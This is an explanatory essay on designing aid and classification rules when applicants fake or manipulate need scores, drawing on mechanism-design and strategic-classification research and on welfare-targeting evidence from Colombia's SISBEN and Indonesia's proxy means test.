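Under the revelation principle, an institution can switch to a rule that rewards honesty without changing who gets what, but only if it can do people's exaggerating for them. The heating fund can't. Under the strict cutoff, people above 0.6 fake a score of 1.0 and get a grant. The honest version would give a grant to anyone who shows 0.6, so these people would no longer need to fake. But Teresa can easily reach 0.6, while reaching 1.0 would take her too much effort. The fund would be back at its first rule, with 800 people qualifying, because the honest version removes most of the faking effort that separated the two groups.

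A version of the revelation principle still holds if the fund treats submitting a score as an action with a cost rather than as a statement. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, show that a designer can still consider only rules under which people truthfully report their situation and then follow a recommendation about which score to submit. The recommended score may be false, so people who are truthful with the designer may still submit fake evidence at the designer's request. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, give conditions under which the principle holds even though misreporting is costly, but a designer has to check them case by case.

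Sometimes the most accurate rule relies on some applicants faking. In *Test Design under Falsification* (2022), Perez-Richet and Skreta study an approver who wants to accept only cases that meet a standard, when applicants can secretly falsify at a cost. The most accurate test sets a stricter standard than the approver wants and relies on deserving applicants to fake to meet it. It also gives undeserving applicants some chance of approval, so that they don't bother to fake. The heating fund's cutoff at 1.0 is a simple case in which faking costs just enough to deter undeserving applicants without giving them a chance of approval.

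Requiring honesty therefore makes targeting less accurate. For the heating fund, accuracy can be measured by adding up how far recipients' natural values lie above 0.6, counting those below as negative. The rising chance scores about 8% less than the strict cutoff, but applicants keep twice as much after subtracting the cost of any faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta make the same comparison, also with evenly spread scores and 40% of people eligible, but with economies of scale in faking. Where the trade-off is most favourable, requiring honesty lowers targeting accuracy by 6.25% and raises applicants' welfare by 144%. With stronger economies of scale, the figures are 4.4% and 209%. They also prove that with such economies, or with constant unit costs, no applicant does worse under the best honest rule than under the most accurate one.

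These percentages somewhat overstate the case for keeping applicants honest, because the rule used for comparison was chosen without regard for what applicants spend. A tougher test is whether a planner who cares about both accuracy and applicants would still prefer an honest rule to every alternative, including rules that permit a little faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta let the planner put one weight on applicants' welfare and another on the harm that faking does to other people, as when parents in Denmark use false addresses to get school places that other families' children then lose. They start from the score at which a prize is just worth giving, lower it according to the first weight and raise it according to the second. If faking across the gap costs at least as much as the prize is worth, the planner does best with a rule that keeps applicants honest.

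For the heating fund, if the value of a grant equals the recipient's score, this means that the two weights must add up to at least 0.4. The fund would have to regard wasting one grant's worth of effort as at least as bad as giving a grant to someone whose score is 0.4 lower than it should be. Meeting this demanding standard guarantees the result, but smaller weights may also be enough. The fund needs a weight of only about 0.03 to prefer the rising chance to the strict cutoff. The condition is also easier to meet when the score is a poor guide to need, as many need scores are, because ranking people precisely by such a score achieves little.

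### Ranking the clear cases and drawing lots near the cutoff

Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, derive a similar rule without requiring honesty. In their model, many people compete for a limited number of items, raising a signal costs everyone the same amount per unit, and the planner cares about both applicants' welfare and how well items match need. They find that such a planner would treat each range of scores in one of three ways.

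The planner uses a strict ranking where it gives people no reason to fake. Where a strict ranking would tempt them to fake, the planner either keeps it and accepts the faking, or removes the temptation completely by letting a person's chance of getting an item rise only as fast as the cost of faking.

Deterring faking only slightly is never a planner's best choice. Among people who still fake, each person's net benefit depends on how hard it is to imitate someone slightly needier, not on the exact odds of getting a grant. Suppose the planner shifts some of the chance of a grant from the needier half of such a group to the less needy half. The needier half then fakes less and the other half fakes more, by just enough to keep everyone's net benefit the same, while more grants go to less needy people. Applicants benefit only when faking stops altogether at some level of need, because needier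 applicants then have less exaggeration to outdo.

For a large programme with places for a sizeable share of applicants, Li and Qiu's best rule ranks the clear cases at both ends and randomises around the cutoff. Some people just above the randomised band may be certain to get the item, but only if they fake. If the heating fund puts only a small weight on applicants' welfare, its best rule might guarantee a grant to anyone showing a score of 0.9, while the chance for lower scores rises from 0 at 0.5 to 29% at about 0.62 and then stays there. People between 0.62 and 0.9 fake a score of 0.9. Only 3% of grants go to people below 0.6, but faking wastes a quarter of the grants' value. As the weight on welfare rises, the band widens until it becomes the slope from 0.4 to 0.8, and the faking disappears.

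People with middling need scores gain most. Those with no realistic chance of a grant are unaffected, and those with the highest scores would have received one anyway. Li and Qiu compare this to Director's law, the claim that public programmes mostly benefit the middle class, although people with middling need scores are a different group. They also cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who used Turkish data and found that allocating college seats at random, especially among students with low scores, reduces stress overall. Exam preparation isn't quite faking, but people near a cutoff face similar pressure.

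As more people apply for a single item, such as one emergency flat for a whole city, the best rule looks more and more like a contest in which the highest score wins. Li and Qiu prove that the best rule still gives the planner a higher payoff than the contest, and that the gap doesn't close however many people apply. In a contest, the few people near the top put a lot of effort into outdoing one another, though they are almost equally needy. Drawing lots among them avoids most of that effort, and the flat still goes to someone with nearly the greatest need.

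### When some people fake more easily than others

In the heating fund, the strict cutoff can pick out the right 400 people, even though most of them are faking, because everyone faces the same cost of faking. If costs differ, a high score could mean great need or skill at paperwork. Frankel and Kartik, who named *Muddled Information* after this problem, also warn that showing people's behaviour to additional observers can make it less informative for the observers who already had it. If a housing office starts to use a score that a clinic designed for its own patients, more depends on the score, and the clinic may no longer be able to trust it.

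In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik consider a designer who allocates resources in proportion to a score that some people can manipulate more than others. The designer wants each person's allocation to match their need as closely as possible. In their numerical example, need and gaming ability have equal variance and are unrelated. Using data collected before anything depended on the score, the designer would choose a weight of 1, which gives one more unit of allocation for each unit of score. Once people respond to that weight, the average squared error is as large as if the designer had ignored the score and given everyone the same amount.

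The designer could then collect new data and estimate the weight again. The estimate falls to 0.5, and because people now have less reason to game, the next one rises to 0.8. Eventually it settles at about 0.68, the weight that best fits the behaviour it produces. The error there is 0.32, compared with 1 for ignoring the score. But the best weight is lower, about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. At 0.68 the rule already makes the best use of the data, so lowering the weight a little adds almost no error for a given level of gaming, while the drop in gaming makes the data noticeably better.

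Both results require an institution that can commit to a rule it will later want to change. At a weight of 0.59, people game less, and a new analysis of the data would put the best weight at 0.74. Switching to that weight would bring the gaming back. The temptation to change the rule is stronger for the heating fund, because a rule that makes everyone honest also reveals exactly which 400 people are the neediest. If applicants suspect that the fund will quietly drop the lottery and pay those 400, they have a reason to start faking again.

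People in greater hardship may also find gaming harder, which Perez-Richet and Skreta think is natural. In Frankel and Kartik's model, faking then squeezes scores together, because people with low natural values add more to theirs. If gaming is mild and the neediest are much worse at it, the best weight can exceed 1, to stretch the differences out again, but it is still lower than the weight that repeated re-estimation would settle on. Frankel and Kartik consider only straight-line rules, and their advice can reverse if the designer wants to reward the ability to game, as an employer might if it reflects effort. The designer of a need-based programme has no such reason, and the case for a flatter rule is stronger if the designer also cares about the burden that gaming places on applicants.

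### What if the fund gets the costs wrong?

A falsification-proof rule depends on an accurate estimate of the falsification cost. That cost includes guilt, fear of discovery and favours from relatives, none of which appear in administrative data. The heating fund's slope is exactly as steep as a cost of 2.5 allows. If the true cost is 2, everyone above 0.3 gains by faking a score of 0.8, and 700 people qualify for guaranteed grants. Underestimating the cost does much less harm, so the fund should choose the gentler slope when in doubt. If it assumed a cost of 2 when the truth was 2.5, the chance of a grant would rise from 0.35 to 0.85, nobody would fake, and the share of grants going to people below 0.6 would increase from 12.5% to just under 16%.

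Faking is harder to prevent when its cost differs between applicants. If half can fake at a cost of 1.25 per unit and the other half at 2.5, a slope of 2.5 leads everyone in the first group who is below 0.8 to fake that score, and the fund again has to pay about 700 grants. To stop all faking, the fund has to set its slope for the group with the lower cost and accept that a quarter of grants go to applicants below 0.6. If even a small group could fake at no cost, stopping all faking would require a lottery. The fund would then probably do better to tolerate a few fakers than to give up on targeting. Li and Qiu leave open whether randomising is still the best policy when people have different means of misrepresentation, so the theory is weakest in what is likely the usual case.

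The models so far also assume that showing one's natural score is free, but proving a disability or a low income is not. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) drops this assumption for the division of a fixed sum among people whose total claims exceed it. Each claimant pays one rate per unit to support the true part of a claim and a rate at least as high to support any false part. People then report truthfully if each extra unit claimed raises the award by at least the first rate and at most the second. If the award rises too slowly, people don't prove all of their need, and if it rises too fast, they exaggerate it.

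Dividing in proportion to claims can't guarantee truthful reports if honest proof costs anything, because in some situations a further true claim brings in almost nothing. The uniform rule has the same problem in a shortage, because someone whose claim exceeds its cap gains nothing by proving more. For two claimants, the rule that tolerates the widest range of costs comes from the Talmud. Each person first receives whatever the other doesn't claim, and they split the rest equally. Each extra pound a person claims, up to the whole sum, therefore brings in 50p. Truthful reporting requires honest proof to cost at most 50p per pound and false proof to cost at least 50p.

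The best rule works over a narrower range of costs as the number of claimants grows. With N claimants, it works when honest proof costs at most 1/N per unit and false proof costs at least 1 − 1/N, so with ten claimants the limits are 10p and 90p per £1. Stricter evidence requirements often raise both costs, so an office that demands more documents to deter liars may drive away honest claimants first.

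### Is it fair to draw lots?

When the chance of getting a grant rises with a person's score, someone with a score of 0.45 sometimes gets one while someone at 0.75 does not. This would be hard to explain to the second person, especially if the decision were about a liver transplant, whereas an official can at least give a reason for a cutoff.

Cutoffs also involve luck. Few need scores are accurate enough to reliably distinguish 0.599 from 0.601, yet a cutoff at 0.6 gives one person everything and the other nothing. Perez-Richet and Skreta credit the economist Ricardo Alonso with the observation that their condition also limits inequality, because it prevents people with similar scores from having very different chances. This property is attractive, but it's an odd basis for a theory of fairness, because the limit depends on how costly it is to lie, which has no obvious connection with what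 people deserve. And even when people have equal chances, some still win the draw and others lose.

When the resource is money, the fund can pay partial grants instead of running a lottery. Teresa would receive a quarter of a grant instead of a 25% chance of a whole one, and her incentives would stay the same if a quarter of the grant is worth a quarter as much to her as the whole. Often the first part of a grant will matter more than the rest, so payments should then rise more gradually at first. Flats and organs can't be divided, so the fund must choose between a planned lottery and whatever allocation a cutoff produces once people have learned to fake need.

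The second option can easily be less fair. When the heating fund draws lots among everyone who reaches 0.6, a person with a natural value of 0.9 has a 62% chance of a grant, the same as someone who faked their way up from 0.4. Under the rule with a rising chance, the first person is certain to get a grant and the second gets nothing. The strict cutoff at 1.0 chooses the right people only if all of them are willing to fake, and an applicant at 0.95 who refuses gets nothing.

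## Machine-learned need scores after people respond to them

The heating fund knew which scores corresponded to real need, but most institutions have to learn this from past cases, often by training a model on records of people's circumstances and what happened to them afterwards. Suppose that in Teresa's city, 80% of families who had spent a week in a shelter were still homeless a year later, compared with 20% of those who hadn't. The model therefore counts shelter nights as a strong sign of need, and the city publishes the formula.

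Now, for every 100 families who would have gone to a shelter anyway, another 100 go who could have stayed with relatives. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second would be homeless a year later, only 100 of the 200 families with shelter nights are in serious need, but the model still predicts 80%. Training it on more of the old records wouldn't help, because they come from a time when hardly anyone slept in a shelter unless they had to.

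### A game with two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its standard form. Its opening example is the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this to select pupils, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

In their game, a designer called Jury first publishes a rule that accepts (+1) or refuses (−1) people based on their features, the signals a model uses. People can then change their features at a cost, and do so if they can get accepted for less than 2, the difference between acceptance and refusal. Jury's payoff is the share of people for whom the decision, made after any changes, is correct for their original features.

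Jury therefore needs a strategy-robust rule, one trained to be accurate after people have responded to it. Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can get close to the best possible accuracy using only the costs and examples from before the gaming, provided the costs are "separable". Roughly, this means that the cost of a move is the cost of the end point minus the cost of the starting point, as with buying books. For the heating fund, where applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.4, the most accurate rule of this kind is the strict cutoff at 1.0. With arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always works.

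Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of how hard it is for spammers to change their messages. Their method beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and significant errors in that model. But Jury's payoff counts only correct decisions, not the effort that applicants waste on reaching the cutoff.

### Retraining on the new data

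Many institutions wait for new data and retrain the model instead of predicting how people will respond. Suppose the heating fund starts with a cutoff of 0.6, can pay everyone who qualifies, and later finds out which recipients needed help. It raises the cutoff by 0.05 whenever most of the people who misreported to reach it turn out not to have needed a grant.

| Round | Cutoff | Natural scores of those who fake | Share of them in real need |
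|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 50% |

The fund stops at 0.80, because refusing the people at the cutoff would now be wrong as often as accepting them. It pays 600 grants, 200 of them to people below 0.6. The fund would have made no mistakes with a cutoff of 1.0, but it never finds this out, because it only has data on how people respond to the cutoffs it has tried.

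*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this process for any model whose predictions change the data. It calls a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better once people had responded to it. The fund's cutoff of 0.80 is stable but not optimal.

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves that retraining settles on a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. β measures how much the slope of the model's loss, its penalty for errors, changes when the data shift, and γ measures how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce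 the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. The proof requires a smooth loss, so it covers a model that predicts a quantity with squared error but not one whose loss is the number of wrong decisions at a cutoff.

Retraining can also alternate between weights without ever settling. To adapt the paper's simplest example, suppose the city gives shelter nights a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is one half or more, so many families book shelter nights that these no longer indicate need, and the best weight for the new data is 0. If the weight is below one half, no families book nights just to raise their scores, and the best weight is 1. The city's weight will then alternate between 1 and 0 forever. In the original example, the optimal weight is one half, which retraining never reaches.

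Perdomo and colleagues show that when retraining does settle, the stable and optimal models are close together if people respond weakly and the loss is steep enough. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two models can otherwise be far apart. They propose searching directly for the model that does best after people respond, and identify conditions that make the search manageable.

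Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that retraining settles slowly when the ratio is just below 1. A ratio of 0.99 can take dozens of times as many rounds as 0.5. They also show that once the ratio is even slightly above 1, finding a nearly stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody expects an efficient method. This holds even with squared error and data that shift linearly. A designer can force the ratio down by pulling the model towards a fixed default, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the solutions worth having. These are worst-case results for models with many parameters, and a city with a five-item score could still search for a stable version by brute force.

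### Keeping the rule secret

If the formula is secret, people may not know what to change. But Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy "is not a robust solution to the problem." Information can leak, and outsiders can work out a rule from its decisions. In Germany, for example, a campaign collected people's credit records to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that uses a strategy-robust rule but keeps it secret, so applicants must guess it from other people's results. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the same rule is published.

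Small errors in applicants' guesses about the cutoff can do a lot of damage. Suppose the heating fund secretly uses its strict cutoff of 1.0, but everyone believes the cutoff is 0.95. Applicants between 0.55 and 0.95 pay to raise their scores to 0.95, and those above it think they already qualify, so almost nobody gets a grant. A strategy-robust cutoff relies on deserving people raising their scores to meet it, and people who do so stop where they think the cutoff is.

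Ghalme and colleagues simulated the effect of keeping a lending rule secret, using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lender. Secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about nine percentage points when simulated applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about four when they had 4,096 each. With few examples, the bank refused about half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a published rule. Prosper's records also show connections between users. One user would have qualified without changing anything, but nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so in the simulation she changed her features and lost the loan.

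This is evidence against combining secrecy with a cutoff designed for well-informed people. Ghalme and colleagues note that the price of opacity can be negative, and that the bank can do well again if it can predict what applicants will believe. A secret rule that nobody has learned would also keep its original accuracy. But applicants rarely stay equally ignorant. A family whose caseworker has seen hundreds of decisions can guess the rule much better than a family that knows no other applicants.

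### Dropping signals that are easy to fake

If the city removed shelter nights from the formula, people could no longer gain by inflating them, but the city would lose whatever information about need they still provided. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the designer does better by reducing the weight on a manipulable score than by ignoring it.

It is also hard to predict which signal people will game. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that when the cost of changing a feature is proportional to the size of the change, people change whichever feature adds the most points for the cost, so they may game a signal that is expensive to fake if it carries enough points. Suppose a shelter night adds 6 points and costs a family £20 worth of trouble, while hiding £100 of savings adds 2 points and costs £5. Hiding savings adds 0.4 points per pound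 and a shelter night adds 0.3, so families hide savings. If the city drops savings from the formula or halves the points for them, families turn to shelter nights instead. The city therefore has to set all the weights together.

### Keeping only causes

A third defence is to use only features that cause the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose income affects whether they repay, while their education only correlates with repayment because both depend on family background. Applicants who respond to a lending rule by earning more become more likely to repay, but those who respond by getting more education may not.

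Their strongest result gives conditions under which a rule that uses only causes makes no errors. Suppose everyone earning over £30,000 repays, nobody earning under £20,000 does, and between those figures repayment depends on circumstances the bank can't observe. The bank sets its cutoff at £30,000. If everyone in the uncertain range is willing to raise their income by as much as £10,000 to get a loan, they reach the cutoff and then repay. The result also requires that the uncertain range has an upper end and that more income never makes repayment less likely. The rule still works if applicants are willing to make more effort than the bank expected.

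Often there is no such range, because chance plays a part at every income. A model that uses only causes then makes errors, but Góis and colleagues prove that its expected loss after people respond has an upper limit, while the loss of a model that uses all the features does not. This difference is less dramatic than it sounds, because their measure of loss penalises confident mistakes without limit, while a model's error rate cannot exceed 100%. Using only causes also leaves out the information in the other features. In their simulations, the best rule kept some weight on the non-causal feature when people could make only small changes, and dropped it only when they could make large ones.

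### When people qualify by becoming needier

In an aid programme, this defence can predict need accurately and still do serious harm. Suppose that without help, families earning under £10,000 always lose their homes and families earning over £20,000 never do. Following the bank's example, the city would subsidise only families earning under £10,000. A family earning £14,000 that valued the subsidy enough would cut its earnings to below £10,000. Every subsidised family would then really need the money, so the score would be perfectly accurate, but the rule would have made that family poorer.

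When a score predicts a good outcome, designers want people to change the causes of that outcome. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) start from the common assumption that gaming takes less effort than real improvement, and look for ways to make improvement worthwhile anyway. In their model, people pass through a series of tests with rising thresholds and rewards. If someone keeps 80% of a skill from one period to the next and values the next period at 90% of the present one, the long-run effort of acquiring the skill falls to 28% of the immediate effort. Honest effort can then be a better choice than repeated cheating. An aid programme would rather people gamed their scores than changed their real circumstances to raise them. If Teresa is going to raise her score either way, her children are better off if she hides two evening shifts than if she gives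 them up.

Góis and colleagues also argue that a rule that is harder to game may benefit people in the long run, because someone who gets a mortgage by gaming the rule may later lose the house. This argument does not carry over to need either, because a family that gets a rent subsidy without needing it risks no comparable loss.

People can't or won't change some causes of need to get help, such as old age, a disability or a flood. Basing aid on these causes doesn't encourage anyone to become worse off, though claimants can still falsify the records. But these causes miss many differences in need. Two families in the same flooded street may have very different savings, and savings are easy to spend or hide.

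### When one group fakes more easily

Suppose the heating fund's 1,000 applicants belong to two groups of 500, each with natural scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. In both groups, the people above 0.6 need a grant. If a grant is worth 1, the effort of raising a score is 2.5 per unit for the first group and 5 for the second, perhaps because the first has more free time or better advice. It is therefore worthwhile for people in the first group to add up to 0.4 to get a grant, but for people in the second to add only up to 0.2. The fund can't set a different cutoff for each group.

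| Published cutoff | First group gets grants from | Second group gets grants from | Grants paid | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 500 | 100, all in first group | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 400 | 50, all in first group | 50, all in second group |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 300 | 0 | 100, all in second group |

With a cutoff of 0.9, the fund spends exactly its intended budget, but it gives 250 grants to the first group and 150 to the second, although their needs are the same. The fund would not be able to detect this problem from its total spending.

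Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. A designer who wants to avoid errors will choose a cutoff between the one that sorts the high-cost group perfectly and the one that sorts the low-cost group perfectly, here 0.8 and 1.0. Anywhere in that range, every wrongly accepted person belongs to the low-cost group and every wrongly refused person to the high-cost group. They also show that with evenly spread scores and costs like these, the total number of errors is the same throughout the range, as it is in the table, so a designer who only counts errors has no reason to prefer one of these cutoffs to another, even though they treat the groups very differently.

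People who get grants also pay unequal amounts for them. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to pay to get it. In the example, a cutoff of 0.8 imposes a burden of 0.125 grants on the first group and 0.25 on the second. At 1.0, the burdens are 0.5 and 1. Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate than the cutoff that ignores gaming imposes a higher burden. If one group has higher costs, the gap between the groups' burdens never narrows as the cutoff rises.

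Groups can face different burdens even if raising a score by the same amount takes them the same effort. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They therefore had to raise their scores more to qualify, and a higher cutoff widened the gap in burden. A need score could likewise place a heavier burden on a group whose hardship appears less in official records, such as people who rent informally and have no tenancy agreement.

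For aid after natural disasters, Milli and colleagues recommend a cutoff between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy, because people in need may find it very hard to change their features. The last section's rule, under which the chance of a grant rises from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at 0.8, does better in this example because nobody in either group gains by faking. It makes as many errors of each kind as the cutoff of 0.9, but they fall equally on both groups. It also saves applicants the effort of faking, which at a cutoff of 0.9 is worth 150 grants.

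Helping the disadvantaged group to compete can backfire. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a designer finds it worthwhile to pay about 44% of the high-cost group's expenses. Because more of that group can now reach a high score, the designer raises the cutoff from about 0.40 to 0.55. Some people in both groups end up worse off and nobody in either group gains, because the designer considers its own errors and spending but not applicants' costs. An agency that paid advisers to help people apply could avoid this by promising not to raise the cutoff in response.

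Hu and colleagues assume that the advantaged group finds gaming easier. If the signal were something poor people could show more easily, such as an empty bank account, the errors would instead favour the people the programme is meant to reach.

### People who don't respond perfectly

The models so far assume that everyone knows the rule and fakes exactly as much as benefits them. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that these assumptions describe people's behavior poorly. If they were true, scores would bunch at every cutoff and none would fall just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show no jump at 620, then a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, although restaurants can post fake reviews.

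The distribution of scores on New York's high school exit exams showed jumps at the pass marks, because teachers who knew the marks were raising pupils' scores to get them over. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading. The standard model may therefore describe intermediaries, who know the rule and control the score, better than it describes the people they report on. But a smooth distribution doesn't prove that nobody is gaming the score. Lenders use different cutoffs and look at other information, which would blur any bunching in credit scores.

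Honest people can also keep retraining from settling on a stable cutoff. Suppose 5% of the heating fund's applicants never fake. When the cutoff reaches 0.80, the new data include a few people with scores between 0.6 and 0.8 who needed help and didn't get it. On those data, a cutoff of 0.6 looks better, because it would add these people and no one else. The fund lowers the cutoff, people with scores as low as 0.2 raise them to 0.6 by faking, and the cutoff starts to rise again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, under the standard model, stable rules cease to exist when any randomly chosen fraction of people don't respond strategically.

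They also show that designing for perfectly strategic people leads to unusually harsh rules. Among a broad class of models in which nobody puts more into gaming than acceptance is worth, the standard model, which assumes perfectly strategic people, produces the optimal rule with the highest social burden. The heating fund's strict cutoff, for example, refuses needy people who won't fake.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly mistaken version of the rule, with mistakes that are random and unbiased. Scores then change smoothly as the rule changes, stable rules exist even when some people don't respond, and the best cutoff is less strict. A designer would still have to check whether some groups systematically know less than others, because in Ghalme and colleagues' simulation, the applicants with the fewest useful contacts made the most damaging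 mistakes.

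## Manipulation in means-tested welfare

The models described so far rely on assumptions about how claimants behave, but welfare programmes provide evidence of it. Governments in Latin America and Asia have scored tens of millions of households since the 1990s, and researchers could sometimes check people's answers against another source.

### Scoring a household by its possessions

A welfare office in a rich country can usually look up income in tax records. Where most people farm or work informally, there are no such records, so many governments estimate income with a proxy means test. *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres* (Martinelli 2009) explains how to build one. Statisticians carefully measure the spending of a sample of households, then use a regression to find how much each household characteristic raises or lowers predicted spending. These typically include family size, the number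 of people per room, the schooling of the head of the household, floor material, running water and appliances. The government then asks other households the same questions and uses the same weights to predict their spending.

Suppose the regression predicts monthly spending per person as $50, plus $12 for a cement floor, $10 for a toilet, $20 for a flat-screen television and $25 for a motorbike, minus $5 for each child. The government helps households whose predicted spending is below $70. Dewi and Agus have three children, a cement floor, a toilet and a flat-screen television, but no motorbike. Their predicted spending is 50 + 12 + 10 + 20 − 15 = $77, so they get nothing. If they hide the television under a cloth before the interviewer arrives, the prediction falls to $57 and they qualify.

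The lie corrects the formula's mistake if they really spend only $60 per person, but it takes money from somebody poorer if they spend $90. The formula will also misclassify plenty of honest households, since a poor family may own one valuable item that it bought in a better year.

Households could also sell possessions, such as a television, to qualify for welfare. Economists worry about this because a proxy means test that counts a toilet or a cow against its owner works like a tax on owning one. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) recalls that people boarded up their windows when England and Scotland taxed windows as a sign of wealth. It reports that Indonesia's proxy means test would amount to a tax of about 15% on consumption if households fully understood it.

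### Colombia's missing scores above 47

Colombia began scoring its poorer households in 1994, under a system called SISBEN. Municipalities sent interviewers door to door with a questionnaire, and a computer program from the central government turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, other benefits.

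Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, print the full scoring formula. A dirt floor added nothing to the score, a cement floor 3.7 points and a tiled floor 5.9. Stated income also counted, so a family with a score of 52 and an income per person of 0.6 times the minimum wage could lower its score to 46.6 by understating its income alone, claiming less than 0.15 times the minimum wage per person.

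Camacho and Conover studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. In the records up to 1997, they found nothing odd around the cutoff, but the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections. Many Colombians thought that having an interview was enough to qualify, so a mayor could win favour by sending interviewers. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, large numbers of people began to appear just below the cutoff, with far fewer just above it.

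To measure this, Camacho and Conover used a bunching test, which looks for an unusual concentration of people on the favourable side of a cutoff. Real poverty should not change abruptly at a line drawn by officials. They calculated the share of people with each score, fitted smooth curves to the shares on either side of 47, and measured the gap between the curves at the cutoff. For single municipalities, they also used a simpler version. If 12% of a town's interviews produced scores in the three points up to 47 and 6% in the next three, the difference of 6 percentage points is divided by 3, giving a gap of 2 percentage points per point of score.

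Nationally, the gap was below 0.1 percentage points every year until 1997. It rose to 0.87 in 1998, 1.21 in 1999 and 1.68 in 2001, and was still about 1.55 in 2003, when a new system replaced the old one. The increase after 1998 suggests that people kept learning how to use the formula, or that more municipalities joined in.

Colombia's deep recession in 1999 could have lowered scores, but it would not have caused a break at 47 points. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not affect anyone's benefits, and found no break at 47. The formula does not create the break either. When Camacho and Conover counted how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers led to each score, the counts changed smoothly across the cutoff.

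### Who changed the answers?

Some households probably lied. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families who hid belongings or even borrowed children. But several patterns are hard to explain unless officials were involved.

One municipality recorded interviews in one day with about 45,000 people who all scored 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their recorded answers on schooling, earnings and possessions were identical. The same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk handled all the interviews. Neither families copying from their neighbours nor a few interviewers selling good answers could have produced this.

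Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people nationwide whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with 50% of people in the 1993 household survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. When the researchers recalculated all the scores from the recorded answers, most matched and the break at 47 remained, so whoever changed the scores had usually changed the answers and not just the total. In four municipalities, the people changing scores were less careful and left whole-number scores that the formula cannot produce.

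Politics seems to have played a part. Colombian mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could still help their party or their own later career. In the six months before an election, the gap at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been closer. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a 0.18-standard-deviation increase in the gap. The relationship disappeared in the preceding six months, as expected if mayors were using the scores to win votes. But this evidence is weaker than the direct evidence of copied answers, because the main estimate comes from only 132 observations and is not clearly different from the estimate of 0.07 for the same months a year earlier.

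Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. This was equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of these people may have been in real need, in which case the officials were correcting a bad formula. But an official who wants votes has no particular reason to choose people in need.

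Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003, kept the new formula secret, and restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities. According to Camacho and Conover, a study by Bottia and colleagues still found manipulation by individuals under the new system. Although an official needs to know the formula to move families just below a cutoff, a family only has to guess that owning a washing machine will count against it.

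### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia has never published its formula, so it shows how people respond when they know only the questions. In 2015 the government interviewed 25 million households, containing 92 million people, to decide who should receive benefits. Banerjee and colleagues persuaded it to add two questions that varied at random across the country's 34 provinces. In 16 provinces, the first was about flat-screen televisions, and in the other 18 it was about the number of rooms, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies on Reported and Actual Asset*. The second was about either active SIM cards or modern toilets.

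The government didn't use the new answers to choose beneficiaries, but it didn't tell anyone. People had learned at village meetings that the census would decide who got help, so they had good reason to think every question counted.

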